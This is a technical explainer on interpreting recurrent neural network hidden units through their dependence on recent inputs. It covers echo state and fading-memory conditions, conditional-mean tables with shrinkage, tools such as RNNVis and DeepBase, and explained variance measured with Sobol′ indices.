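# Interpreting the hidden units of recurrent neural networks through their dependence on past inputs

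## What does it mean for a hidden unit to depend on past inputs?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes sequential data, such as text, music or sensor readings, one input at a time. It carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from each time step to the next. A hidden unit is one coordinate of this vector, and its activation is the value of that coordinate at a given time step. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, without assigning a meaning to any single unit. One way to interpret a unit after training is to study which past inputs its activation depends on, and how. However, in the literal sense of "depends", the activation nearly always depends on all past inputs.

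### The recurrent update

The usual motivation for a hidden state is economy. A model that predicts the next token (a character or a word) from the last few tokens has to store a number for every combination, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that this count grows exponentially with the number of tokens. An RNN instead keeps a state and updates it by a fixed rule,

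$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the step before. The same $f$ with the same parameters applies at every step, so the network does not grow when the sequence does.

In the most common version $f$ is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $U$ the input weights and $b$ a constant offset for each unit. The function tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1. The ReLU version replaces $\tanh(z)$ with $\max(0, z)$, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so activations have no upper bound. Researchers still study very small networks of this kind. For example, *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2026 as test cases for interpretability, includes one-layer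 ReLU RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

Only the current input enters the update directly. Earlier inputs can affect a unit only through $h_{t-1}$, but any coordinate of $h_{t-1}$ can carry their influence. A unit with no weight onto itself may therefore still respond to an old input whose effect was retained in another unit.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add gates to this scheme. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, write the LSTM with two carried vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a second vector $h_t$. With $g_t$ for the forget gate, the cell update is

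$$c_t = g_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ z_t,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $z_t$ is a candidate value that the network computes from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. The forget gate $g_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network also computes afresh from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ at every step. An output gate then scales $\tanh(c_t)$ to give $h_t$. What the gates add is a rate of forgetting that varies with the input. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps half of an old contribution for 69 steps; if the gate drops close to 0 for a single step, the contribution is gone. Both vectors pass from step to step, so the coordinates of both are hidden units.

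### Unrolling, lags and windows

Since $h_{t-1}$ came out of the same rule, one can substitute the rule into itself, and go on until the sequence runs out:

$$h_t = f(x_t, f(x_{t-1}, f(x_{t-2}, \dots f(x_1, h_0) \dots ))).$$

The right-hand side now depends only on the inputs and the starting state $h_0$. Each unit is one coordinate of the result, so it is a function of the whole input history and $h_0$. We have not made any approximations yet.

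The lag of an input is the number of steps it lies before the present, so $x_t$ has lag 0 and $x_{t-1}$ has lag 1. The window of length $k$ is the $k$ most recent inputs, which have lags 0 to $k-1$. Dive into Deep Learning uses the word "machine" as an example for a network that reads characters. After three steps, the network has read "m", "a" and "c", so "c" has lag 0, "m" has lag 2, and the window of length two is "ac".

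When the inputs are symbols such as letters, the network receives a vector that stands for each symbol, either fixed in advance or learned along with the other weights, as Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) describe for words in *LSTMVis*. A lag then refers to the whole symbol, not to the separate numbers in its vector. For real-valued inputs, one can measure dependence with derivatives. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) collects the blocks $\partial h_t / \partial x_\tau$, each of which gives the sensitivity of the entire hidden state to the input at one time $\tau$ (each row gives the sensitivity of one unit). Symbols have no intermediate values between "a" and "b" along which to differentiate, so the natural measure is how much the activation changes when one letter replaces another.

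### A leaky unit

Take a network with one unit and no squashing function,

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

whose inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. At each step the unit keeps half of its old value and adds the new input, hence "leaky". It is a stripped-down relative of the leaky-integrator units in Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, which also keep a fixed fraction of their previous value but add a tanh of inputs and other units.

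Two substitutions give $h_t = x_t + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.25\,x_{t-2} + 0.125\,h_{t-3}$ and the pattern is clear. After $t$ steps

$$h_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} 0.5^k x_{t-k} + 0.5^t h_0,$$

and once the unit has run for a while the last term is negligible, which leaves $h_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} 0.5^k x_{t-k}$.

If the last three inputs were +1, −1 and +1, counting back from lag 0, they contribute 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the activation. All older inputs together can add or subtract at most 0.25, so the activation lies between 0.5 and 1. Knowing the input at each further lag halves the width of that interval.

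Old inputs still leave a trace in the activation. The eight possible windows of length three give eight intervals that fill the range from −2 to 2 and meet only at their ends, and longer windows divide the range in the same way. Apart from a few borderline values, the exact value of $h_t$ therefore determines the sign of every input the unit ever received. But flipping the input at lag 20 changes the activation by only about two millionths. "Depend" can thus refer to whether an input can be recovered from the activation or to how far the input moves it, and the second sense is the useful one for describing a unit.

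### When a window is enough

In the leaky unit, the effects of the starting state and of old inputs fade at the same rate. In general, these are two distinct kinds of fading, and the literature has a name for each.

Jaeger's *echo state property* deals with the starting state. A network has it if an input history that reaches back forever is compatible with only one present state. Equivalently, each unit $i$ has an "echo function" $e_i$ such that

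$$h_{t,i} = e_i(x_t, x_{t-1}, x_{t-2}, \dots),$$

with $h_0$ gone from the formula. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives the idea in plain terms: the initialisation does not matter and each state is a function of the inputs alone. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, require that exactly one sequence of states obeys the update for any given infinite past, so that a solution must exist as well as be unique.

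A system has *fading memory* if two input signals that are close in the recent past, though perhaps not in the remote past, yield present outputs that are close (Benavoli, Binder and Chen, 2026, *Efficiently and Reliably Measuring Information Processing Capacity in Dynamical Systems via Kernels*). Mathematically, the output is a continuous function of the input sequence, under a distance that gives less weight to older entries. Ortega and Rossmannek's proof uses a distance that multiplies a difference at lag $k$ by $2^{-k}$. Other distances give slightly different notions of fading memory, and Ortega and Rossmannek remark in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) that the literature does not define the term consistently.

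*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) informally explains fading memory as an exponentially diminishing influence of older inputs, which is a stricter condition than continuity. The leaky unit meets this condition, but the unit $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ has fading memory without meeting it. If this unit starts at 1 and receives only zeros, its state is still about 0.12 after a hundred steps, whereas the leaky unit's would be roughly $10^{-30}$.

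Ortega and Rossmannek prove that, given both properties, for any input history and any tolerance there is a window length such that replacing all older inputs with any others changes the present state by less than the tolerance. This is the guarantee needed to describe the state by recent inputs. For a tanh network that reads a finite alphabet, the echo state property alone provides this guarantee, and the same window length works for all histories at a given tolerance. ReLU activations are unbounded, so this result does not automatically extend to ReLU networks. These theorems concern the whole hidden state, but they also apply to each unit, because no coordinate can change by more than the vector does.

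How long is the window? Miller and Hardt give a bound for networks that contract, meaning that under any common input the distance between two states shrinks at every step by at least a factor $\lambda < 1$. To get the state right to within $\varepsilon$ it suffices to keep

$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda} \frac{L B}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}$$

inputs and start from zero before them. Here $B$ bounds the size of the inputs and $L$ bounds how strongly the state reacts to a change in the current one. For the leaky unit, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $L = B = 1$, so a tolerance of 0.01 needs eight inputs, and seven really are too few. With $\lambda = 0.99$ and the rest unchanged the formula gives 917. Fading memory guarantees that some window will do. It does not promise a short one.

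### When it is not

Jaeger gives two tests on the recurrent weights $W$ of tanh networks without an offset. If the largest singular value of $W$ (the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector) is below 1, the network has the echo state property for all inputs. If any eigenvalue of $W$ exceeds 1 in absolute value and zero is a permitted input, the network lacks the property. Many networks meet neither condition. In Jaeger's experience they behaved well, though he had no proof.

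His example of failure has a single unit, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$. When every input is zero, the unit settles near +0.96 if it started above zero and near −0.96 if it started below. The inputs are identical in the two cases, so no window of past inputs, however long, determines the unit's value. A remote input can have the same lasting effect as the starting value. A single input of −3 moves the unit from the upper value to the lower, where it stays as long as zeros follow. A text network that matches quotation marks, which Strobelt and colleagues mention as a known ability of RNNs, must remember the opening mark in a similar way.

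But this same unit does have the echo state property when its inputs are restricted to values between 3 and 4. Large inputs push tanh onto its flat part, where differences between states shrink. Whether a window determines a unit therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network, and the weights alone may not be enough to tell.

Miller and Hardt trained one-layer RNNs and LSTMs on text, music and airline queries, and without constraints every one of them violated the contraction condition. That condition covers all conceivable states and inputs. When they used only sequences from the data and searched for the worst pair of states by gradient ascent, their character-level LSTM contracted over blocks of about 80 steps and their word-level LSTM over blocks of about 100. These results concern the whole state and come from small models of 2018, and 80 characters is much more than "a few past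 inputs". *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* later proved fading memory for generic inputs, whatever the design of the model. It guarantees a stable number of solutions rather than a single one, so the starting state may still matter.

In practice no network has an infinite past. A run begins at some $h_0$, and the usual way to reduce its influence is to discard the first steps, called the burn-in. Jaeger dropped 100 steps in his first example and 1,000 for a network that forgot more slowly. Ortega and Rossmannek give an example where this can fail. The state $x$ lies on a circle, represented by the interval from 0 to 1 with its ends joined, and becomes $x^2$ at each step. Every starting point ends up at 0, so every start is eventually forgotten. This takes a handful of steps from 0.5, but from 0.999999 the state has only reached about 0.35 after twenty, and the time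 needed grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1. No single burn-in works for all starting points, and the echo state property fails. Short sequences avoid this problem. The model in *AlgZoo* with 16 hidden units reads ten numbers, so a window of length ten covers its entire history.

### Why describe a unit by its inputs?

The update rule describes a unit exactly, but it does so in terms of the previous values of all the other units, which are just as opaque. Small size also helps less than one might expect. That 16-unit model has 432 parameters in all, and every one can be inspected, yet ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough to derive an estimate from the model's mechanism that is as accurate as running the model on random samples with the same amount of computation.

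People can read a network's inputs, so they can understand and apply a description such as "high when the last character was a space and the one before it a full stop" without knowing the weights. For this reason, Strobelt and colleagues built their visual tool to connect the hidden state to "human understandable inputs". A user selects a phrase and a threshold, sees which units stay above the threshold throughout the phrase, and has the tool search a large data set for other phrases with a similar pattern. If the matches have nothing in common with the first phrase, the user's guess about those units was wrong.

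The search goes from activations back to inputs, but one can also go the other way and predict the activation from the inputs at a few chosen lags, for instance by averaging the activation over all occasions when those inputs had the same values. One then compares the prediction with the unit's actual activation on new text. For the leaky unit and the window +1, −1, +1, the prediction is 0.75, and the true activation is always within 0.25 of it.

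## How is a hidden unit approximated from a few past inputs?

The prediction of 0.75 for the leaky unit is a conditional mean, the unit's average activation over all the times the chosen inputs had those values. The older inputs have independent random signs, so they contribute zero on average. Such a mean exists for any unit and any choice of lags, and no function of the chosen inputs predicts the activation with a smaller mean squared error.

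### Why the average is the best choice

Write $h$ for the unit's activation at a time step and $z$ for the inputs at the chosen lags, say the current character and the one before. The conditional mean is $m(z) = E[h \mid z]$. Let $g(z)$ be any rival prediction from the same inputs. Adding and subtracting $m(z)$ inside the square gives

$$E[(h-g(z))^2] = E[(h-m(z))^2] + 2\,E[(h-m(z))(m(z)-g(z))] + E[(m(z)-g(z))^2].$$

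The middle term is zero. Among the occasions that share one value of $z$, the difference $m(z)-g(z)$ is a fixed number, while $h-m(z)$ averages to zero because $m(z)$ is the average of $h$ over those same occasions. The last term is a square and cannot be negative. So the rival's error is at least that of the conditional mean, and the two are equal only if $g$ and $m$ agree on every combination of inputs that actually occurs. (The proof needs $h$ to have a finite variance, which tanh guarantees.)

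An extra lag can never make the best possible prediction worse, because a function of two inputs need not depend on both. This holds for the true averages, but not necessarily for averages estimated from a finite text.

The conditional mean is the best prediction in squared error, but it may still be poor. For example, the unit from the previous section settles near +0.96 or −0.96 when its inputs are zero. If it spends half its time in each state, its conditional mean after a run of zeros is 0, a value the unit almost never takes.

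The conditional mean depends on the text as well as the network. Suppose that the leaky unit's inputs are no longer independent, and each one repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. A current input of +1 then makes it likely that the earlier inputs were +1 too. The average activation given a current +1 rises from 1 to about 1.67, although the weight on the current input is still 1. The average includes the effects of other inputs correlated with the one at the chosen lag, so it is right for prediction but does not measure what the current input itself does to the unit.

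### From recorded activations to a table

For symbolic inputs the procedure is mostly bookkeeping.

1. Run the trained network over a long text and record the activation at every step after the burn-in.
2. Choose the lags, by a guess or by one of the methods for ranking them.
3. Group the time steps so that all the steps in a group have the same inputs at the chosen lags.
4. Average the activation within each group and store the average with the number of steps behind it.
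5. Go through a new text, look up the inputs at the chosen lags at each step, and take the stored average as the prediction.
6. Compare the predictions with the activations that the network produces on the new text. The old text will not do, because a large table can fit it partly by chance.

The grouping depends only on the text, so one pass over the text is enough for all the units of a network. Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) calculate in *DeepBase* that storing the activations of 128 units over 6.2 million characters takes 3.1 GB. Conditional means can be computed without storing the activations, by keeping a running sum for each unit and each pair of byte values. At four bytes a sum, this takes about 34 MB for 128 units.

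*DeepBase* scores hidden units against functions of the input, such as one that returns 1 inside the keyword SELECT and 0 elsewhere. Its main example is a 500-unit LSTM that completes database queries character by character. Sellam and colleagues suggest several hypotheses about this network, including that it simply learned to predict from the last few characters. In their plot of four units over one short query, one unit seems to dip at white space and another seems to rise there. They call such readings guesses and want a formal test over all units and queries. A function that approximates a unit from its last few inputs can be scored in the same way, except that it is estimated from the activations instead of written by hand.

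In this small example with invented numbers, a character network reads text containing only "a", "b" and spaces, and the chosen lags are 0 and 1. The network runs for 1,000 steps. Each cell gives one unit's average activation, with the number of steps in that average in brackets.

| Previous character | Current "a" | Current "b" | Current space |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.10 (100) | −0.20 (192) | −0.60 (108) |
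| "b" | 0.20 (170) | −0.10 (100) | −0.50 (110) |
| space | 0.80 (130) | 0.30 (88) | 0.40 (2) |

The unit's activation is high at the first letter of a word, especially if that letter is "a". For the new text "ab a", the predictions start at the second character because the first has no predecessor. The predicted activations are −0.20 for "b" after "a", −0.50 for the space after "b", and 0.80 for "a" after the space.

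An approximation that used lag 0 alone would predict 0.37 for every "a", the average of the first column weighted by its counts. None of the three cells in that column is close to 0.37. The approximation would miss the unit's most obvious response, which is to the start of a word.

### Rare combinations

The average for the double space, 0.40, is the least reliable in the table because it comes from only two steps. If the activations at those steps were 0.9 and −0.1, the activation at a third could be almost anything.

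With a realistic alphabet, most cells are like this. A byte has 256 possible values, which gives 65,536 pairs and 16.8 million triples. If 6.2 million characters were spread evenly, they would supply about 95 steps for each pair and fewer than one for every two triples. Real text is uneven. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted short token sequences in a large web corpus and found many that are over a million times more frequent than an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. A table fitted to text will therefore have very reliable entries for a few combinations, unreliable ones for many, and none for most.

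A cell's average predicts new text less accurately when the cell contains few examples. Suppose the activations in a cell vary around their true mean with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average is computed from $n$ separate occasions. Its expected squared error on new text is then $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$, so with a single occasion the error is twice what it would be if the mean were known. The fallback is the average for one lag alone, which is computed from far more data but differs from the cell's true mean by some amount $d$, so its error is $\sigma^2 + d^2$. The cell's own average has the lower expected error only when $n$ exceeds $\sigma^2/d^2$.

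One need not pick a side. *Shrinkage* blends the two,

$$\hat m = \frac{n\,\bar h + \kappa\,p}{n+\kappa},$$

where $\bar h$ is the cell's own average, $p$ is the single-lag average and $\kappa$ is the number of occasions that the fallback counts for. The best value of $\kappa$ is $\sigma^2/d^2$, with a typical gap in place of the unknown one. In the table the typical gap is around 0.2, and if activations scatter by about 0.4 within a cell, $\kappa$ is 4. The prediction for "a" after a space barely moves, from 0.80 to 0.79. The one for the double space drops from 0.40 to −0.23, since the average for a current space is −0.54.

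Given enough text, a shrunken table can still represent any function of the two lags. But it smooths away real exceptions among rare pairs, and its estimates depend on the fallback. If we instead shrink the double space towards the average after a space (0.60), we get 0.53. We can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth from only two occurrences.

The analyst can also run the network again, inserting a rare pair after many different stretches of real text and averaging the resulting activations. But this average measures something different from the average in running text, because the pair is inserted in contexts where it would seldom occur. For the leaky unit with repeating inputs, inserting +1 after randomly chosen histories gives an average of 1, not the 1.67 observed in running text.

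### Simpler forms than a full table

Merging symbols into classes reduces the number of cells. With eight classes, such as letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks, two lags have 64 pairs of classes instead of 65,536 pairs of bytes. This keeps any interaction between classes but loses the differences within a class. In the small table, merging "a" and "b" at lag 1 replaces the two values for a current "a" after a letter, 0.10 and 0.20, with 0.16. Merging them at lag 0 would lose much more, because the two letters differ there by 0.30 or more. A grouping that works well for one lag or unit can therefore work badly for another.

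Sums keep the symbols apart but restrict how the lags combine. The simplest is

$$h_t \approx c + f_0(x_t) + f_1(x_{t-1}),$$

with 256 numbers for each lag. One has to fit the terms together. Adding up separately computed averages would count twice whatever neighbouring characters have in common. The sum cannot represent a unit for which the effect of one character depends on another. In the table, having "a" instead of "b" as the current character raises the activation by 0.30 after either letter but by 0.50 after a space, and no choice of $f_0$ and $f_1$ reproduces both. The best fit gives 0.75 and 0.39 for the two letters after a space, where the table has 0.80 and 0.30. It also gives 0.02 for the double space, a sensible compromise between the two fallbacks above.

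Pairwise terms such as $f_{01}(x_t, x_{t-1})$ fix this by capturing dependence on two lags together. With only two lags, the pairwise term is as large as the full table, so the sum is smaller only when there are three or more. With three lags, the single and pairwise terms need about 197,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full table. They still miss any dependence that involves all three lags at once. For example, if a unit equals the product of three independent inputs of ±1, its average given any one or two of them is zero, so the sum predicts nothing, even though the three inputs determine the unit completely.

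Putting linear weights on past symbols amounts to summing terms that each depend on a single lag. The usual encoding gives each symbol a vector with a 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so the weights at each lag form a table with one value per symbol. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), in a study of next-symbol prediction, compares stacking these vectors with using a single vector that has one place for every combination of symbols. For $n$ past symbols from an alphabet of $N$, the stacked vectors have $nN$ entries and the combination vector has $N^n$. The paper proves that a matrix followed by a ReLU turns the short encoding into the long one. For example, adding the entry for "space at lag 1" to the entry for "a at lag 0" and subtracting 1 gives 1 if both are present and 0 or −1 otherwise. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the output is 1 only when both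 symbols are present. Linear weights alone do not detect such combinations.

Linear weights are more restrictive for real-valued inputs, because each input's contribution must be proportional to its value. If a unit responds to the size of an input but not its sign, that input gets a weight of zero when positive and negative values are equally common.

A small decision tree is a sequence of yes/no questions that ends in a predicted value. A tree for the table could first ask whether the previous character is a space. If it is, the tree then asks whether the current character is "a". If it isn't, the tree asks whether the current character is a space and, if not, whether it is "a". The resulting five end points reproduce every cell to within 0.07 except the double space. A tree can represent an interaction among many lags as long as few combinations matter, but it needs many end points when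 many inputs each add a little. To match the conditional mean of the leaky unit over eight lags, a tree needs 256 end points, whereas a linear formula needs eight weights. Building a tree by choosing one question at a time can also stop too early. If the unit is the product of two independent signs, no first question reduces the error, so the procedure never reaches the second question that would.

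In *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (2020), Shen, Wu and colleagues rejected linear and tree-based approximations of a network because they questioned whether, or when, these reflect the network's behaviour. For a single unit, this objection can be partly tested by comparing the approximation with the unit's true activation at every step. The objection still applies to inputs unlike those in the test text.

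### The expected response to a word

*Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known application of conditional averages to hidden units, and it uses only one lag. It presents RNNVis, a visual tool that explains each unit by the words that change its value most.

They start from the change in the hidden state when the network reads a word, $\Delta h_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. If the state starts at zero, the final state is the sum of all these changes, and a word's change therefore contributes a factor of its own to the (unnormalised) probability of each output class. The same word does not always cause the same change, because the update also depends on the state before it. So Ming and colleagues average over all occurrences of the word $w$:

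$$s_i(w) = E[\Delta h_{t,i} \mid x_t = w].$$

This is the *expected response* of unit $i$ to the word. The explanation of a unit is a list of the words with the largest positive or negative expected responses. For LSTMs, they use changes in the cell state, which they regard as the long-term memory.

They illustrate this with a two-layer LSTM that has 600 cell units in each layer and was trained on the Penn Tree Bank, a standard benchmark for language models. They sort the units of the last layer by their expected response to "he" and plot the spread of the actual responses to "he", "she" and "for". The units at the two ends of the plot respond strongly to both "he" and "she", positively at one end and negatively at the other. The sorting alone guarantees some such pattern for "he", but "she" also produces nearly the same profile in that order, while "for" produces a very different one. In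 a smaller LSTM with 200 units per layer, units 48 and 123 both respond to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs.

RNNVis also groups words and units together by their expected responses. For the smaller LSTM, this gave one cluster with prepositions such as "with" and "by", another with modal verbs such as "would" and "could", and a third that mixed adjectives, determiners and pronouns. This kind of grouping gets the classes that a table needs from data, but the responses support those classes only at lag 0.

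The expected response to a word is the lag-0 conditional mean, which is the average activation after the word, minus the average activation just before it. A unit that stays high inside quotation marks may show little response to a word that occurs only inside quotations, since it was already high when the word arrived. The two measures can differ greatly. For the leaky unit with repeating inputs, the average activation given a current input of +1 is 1.67, but the expected response is only 0.33.

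By design, the expected response leaves out all the earlier words, so it can hide differences that depend on them, as one of Ming and colleagues' own cases shows. They trained a GRU (a gated network similar to an LSTM but with a single state vector) with 50 units to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in reverse order. At the word "though", the cluster of units associated with negative words changed much more in the first sentence, where "though" followed praise. An average over all occurrences of "though" merges the two cases. A table with a second lag would not obviously separate them either, because the word just before "though" is "food" in the first sentence and "helpful" in the second, and the "not" that negates "helpful" is one word further back.

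The averages still helped reveal a problem in the training data. Words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display for this network, which led Ming and colleagues to discover that positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by about three to one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the strong negative words appeared. These results don't measure how well the current word predicts a unit's response. The plots show the spread of responses around the average, but the researchers do not calculate how much of the variance the current word explains.

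### Units that read measurements

In forecasting, the inputs are real numbers whose exact values rarely repeat, so grouping time steps by identical inputs leaves too few in each group to average over. Shen and colleagues studied networks that predict air pollution in Hong Kong from hourly measurements of pollutants and weather in the surrounding region. They split the values of each input feature at the 25th and 75th percentiles to form low, middle and high groups of time steps, just as symbols can be merged into classes.

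They then compare whole distributions instead of averages. For each group they compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the unit's activations in that group and the cumulative curve of all its activations. Gaps that fail a significance test count as zero, and the largest of the three values is the strength of the link between the unit and the feature. In their example, the activations of unit 92 shift with the level of fine particles (PM2.5) but look the same at every level of sulphur dioxide. Unit 93 is more sensitive to sulphur dioxide.

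Comparing distributions can reveal a feature that changes how widely a unit's activation varies without changing its average, which a conditional mean would miss. However, the comparison does not predict the activation. The significance test is also lenient for large samples. With 10,000 values in a group and 40,000 overall, it counts any gap above about 0.014 as significant. Consecutive hours are far from independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test's formula assumes.

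Shen and colleagues chose this method because artificially changing the inputs is slow and gives unreliable results when features are correlated. But correlated features also cause problems for grouping, as repeating inputs did for the leaky unit. If coarse and fine particle levels rise together, a unit that uses only one of them will appear to respond to both.

The groups use measurements from the same time step as the activation, so this description is also at lag 0. The system tracks importance over time using gradients of the network's final forecast, which describe the output rather than any individual unit. The same grouping could be applied at earlier steps. Combining three levels at two lags would give nine groups for each feature.

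### Recent tokens in newer models

Later work has looked for traces of recent tokens in larger recurrent networks and in state-space models, which also carry a state from step to step. Most of this work studies outputs or whole states rather than single units. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that the output probabilities of both RNNs and transformers correlate highly with n-gram probabilities (estimated by counting short runs of words), especially early in training. A network could produce such outputs even if no single unit closely tracked the last few words.

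Two papers give more direct evidence about the hidden state. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) plots the 64-dimensional hidden states of a small model trained on n-gram rules. States that follow the same last $n$ words cluster together. The task required only those words, so this is the most favourable case for approximating the state from recent inputs. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences* (2024) tested whether GRUs represent pairs of adjacent inputs in separate linear subspaces of the state. Interventions on the state supported this for medium-sized networks but not for the smallest.

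*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the table of averages. Its "population averaging" method takes the mean hidden state over all occurrences of a word, then keeps the units that stay within a set tolerance of their mean at every occurrence. For these units, the lag-0 conditional mean is nearly exact at that word, although a unit that hardly ever moves would also pass. The method then detects the word from the units, the reverse of a few-lag approximation, by checking whether the selected units are close enough to their averages. Wu and colleagues applied it to the 100 most frequent English words in several models, including RWKV, a language model based on an RNN, and Mamba, a state-space model, and report reliable detection.

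Decoding the current word from a state is little evidence that the word predicts the state well. A state may reveal the current word perfectly and still vary a great deal for unrelated reasons, just as the leaky unit's exact value reveals all its inputs. Wu and colleagues warn that averaging obscures differences when a network responds to the same word differently in different contexts. They trained small RNNs on the words CDAB, AB and ABCD scattered among Es, where "CD" calls for a different continuation in each of the two longer words. The trained network went through a more varied set of states than an untrained one, which they interpret as a way of keeping contexts apart. A further lag would usually be enough to separate the two cases here, because two steps before the "D" there is a "B" in ABCD and normally an "E" in CDAB.

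Dooms and Wilhelm added a lookup table of this kind to a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions. They applied it to transformers, which have no recurrent state. The table stores one vector for each token, so the learned directions only need to account for what the current token does not. On GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the reconstructions were as accurate as those without the table but used about 25% fewer active directions.

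Dooms and Wilhelm also ran the model on only the last few tokens and compared its activations with those from the full text. Three tokens were generally adequate, as measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two whole vectors and can be high even when single units are far off. An RNN can be approximated the same way by starting it from a zero state a few steps back, which gives a value for every combination of recent inputs, however rare. But that value depends only on the recent inputs, so by the proof above its squared error is at least that of the true conditional mean. A table of averages for several tokens at once would be the natural next step, which they leave to future work and consider mostly an engineering problem.

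## How is the explained variance measured?

Explained variance, or R², measures how well a table of average activations describes a unit. It compares the spread of the averages with the scatter of the activations around them. In the table for the invented unit that reads "a", "b" and spaces, the averages run from −0.60 to 0.80. If the activations behind each average scatter by 0.01, the table is almost exact, but if they scatter by 0.8, the unit's activation is hard to predict from the last two characters.

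### One ratio with several names

The proof that the conditional mean is the best prediction compared it with an arbitrary rival $g(z)$. Let the rival be the constant $E[h]$, and write $x_S$ for the inputs at the chosen set of lags $S$. The same identity then becomes the *law of total variance*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = E[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid x_S)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[h \mid x_S]).$$

The first term on the right is the average scatter within groups of steps that share the same chosen inputs. The other term is the variance of the group averages. Dividing by the total gives

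$$R^2_S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[h \mid x_S])}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(h \mid x_S)]}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

R² is 0 when every group has the same average and 1 when the chosen inputs completely determine the activation. In the small table, the count-weighted variance of the nine averages is 0.174. If the standard deviation inside each cell is 0.4, as in the earlier shrinkage example, the within-cell variance is 0.16 and R² is 0.174/0.334, or 52%. The current character alone explains 36% of the variance.

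R² is based on squared errors, so the typical error shrinks more slowly than R² rises. The root-mean-square error of the prediction is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the unit's standard deviation. At an R² of 75%, the error is still half of what always guessing the mean would give, and at 99% it is a tenth.

This ratio arose separately in several fields. Karl Pearson's correlation ratio is its square root, and *Sample–based Estimation of Correlation Ratio with Polynomial Approximation* (2007) describes the correlation ratio as closely related to I. M. Sobol′'s indices. In analysis of variance, which compares group averages, the ratio is called eta squared. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how a model's inputs affect its output, it is the *closed Sobol′ index* of a set of inputs, a term that *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021)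 uses. Here the model is the map from past inputs to one unit's activation.

### Two runs instead of a table

One can also obtain R² without estimating conditional means. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls the indices "more or less evident" and regards the algorithm for computing them as the real advance. One runs the network twice, with the same inputs at the chosen lags and independently drawn inputs at all other lags. Over many such pairs of runs, the correlation between the unit's two activations equals $R^2_S$.

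Given the shared inputs, the two activations are independent and both have the mean $m(x_S)$, so their product averages $E[m(x_S)^2]$. Subtracting the squared overall mean gives their covariance, $\mathrm{Var}(m(x_S))$, which is the numerator of R². For the leaky unit, the activations from two runs that share only the current input have a covariance of 1, which is 75% of the unit's variance of 4/3.

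Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) call this the *pick-freeze* method in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* and point out two drawbacks. It needs $N(d+2)$ evaluations of the model for $d$ inputs and $N$ samples, and the analyst must be able to choose the inputs. They therefore prefer "given-data" methods, which group whatever samples are available, as the table of averages does. An RNN accepts any inputs, but characters in text depend strongly on each other, so filling in the other characters independently produces strings that no one would write. To match the R² of running text, the new characters would have to follow the distribution of real text given the shared ones.

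Sobol′ also proves that if the unchosen inputs are fixed at arbitrary values instead of averaged over, the share of variance left unexplained is at least $1-R^2_S$. If the values are drawn at random, the share is twice $1-R^2_S$ on average, and less than three times $1-R^2_S$ at least half the time. This is relevant to the shortcut of running a network on only its last few inputs. With lags 0 and 1 known, the leaky unit's conditional mean leaves 6.25% of the variance unexplained, whereas fixing the older inputs at random values leaves 12.5% on average and up to 25%. Starting the leaky unit from zero does as well as using the conditional mean, but starting a tanh network from zero may leave more variance unexplained than its conditional mean does.

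### Main effects and interactions

R² for a set of lags does not show how the lags share the work. When the inputs at different lags are independent, a unique decomposition does. For two lags it reads

$$h = \mu + h_0(x_t) + h_1(x_{t-1}) + h_{01}(x_t, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and

$$\begin{aligned} h_0(x_t) &= E[h \mid x_t] - \mu, \\ h_1(x_{t-1}) &= E[h \mid x_{t-1}] - \mu, \\ h_{01}(x_t,x_{t-1}) &= E[h \mid x_t,x_{t-1}] - \mu - h_0(x_t) - h_1(x_{t-1}). \end{aligned}$$

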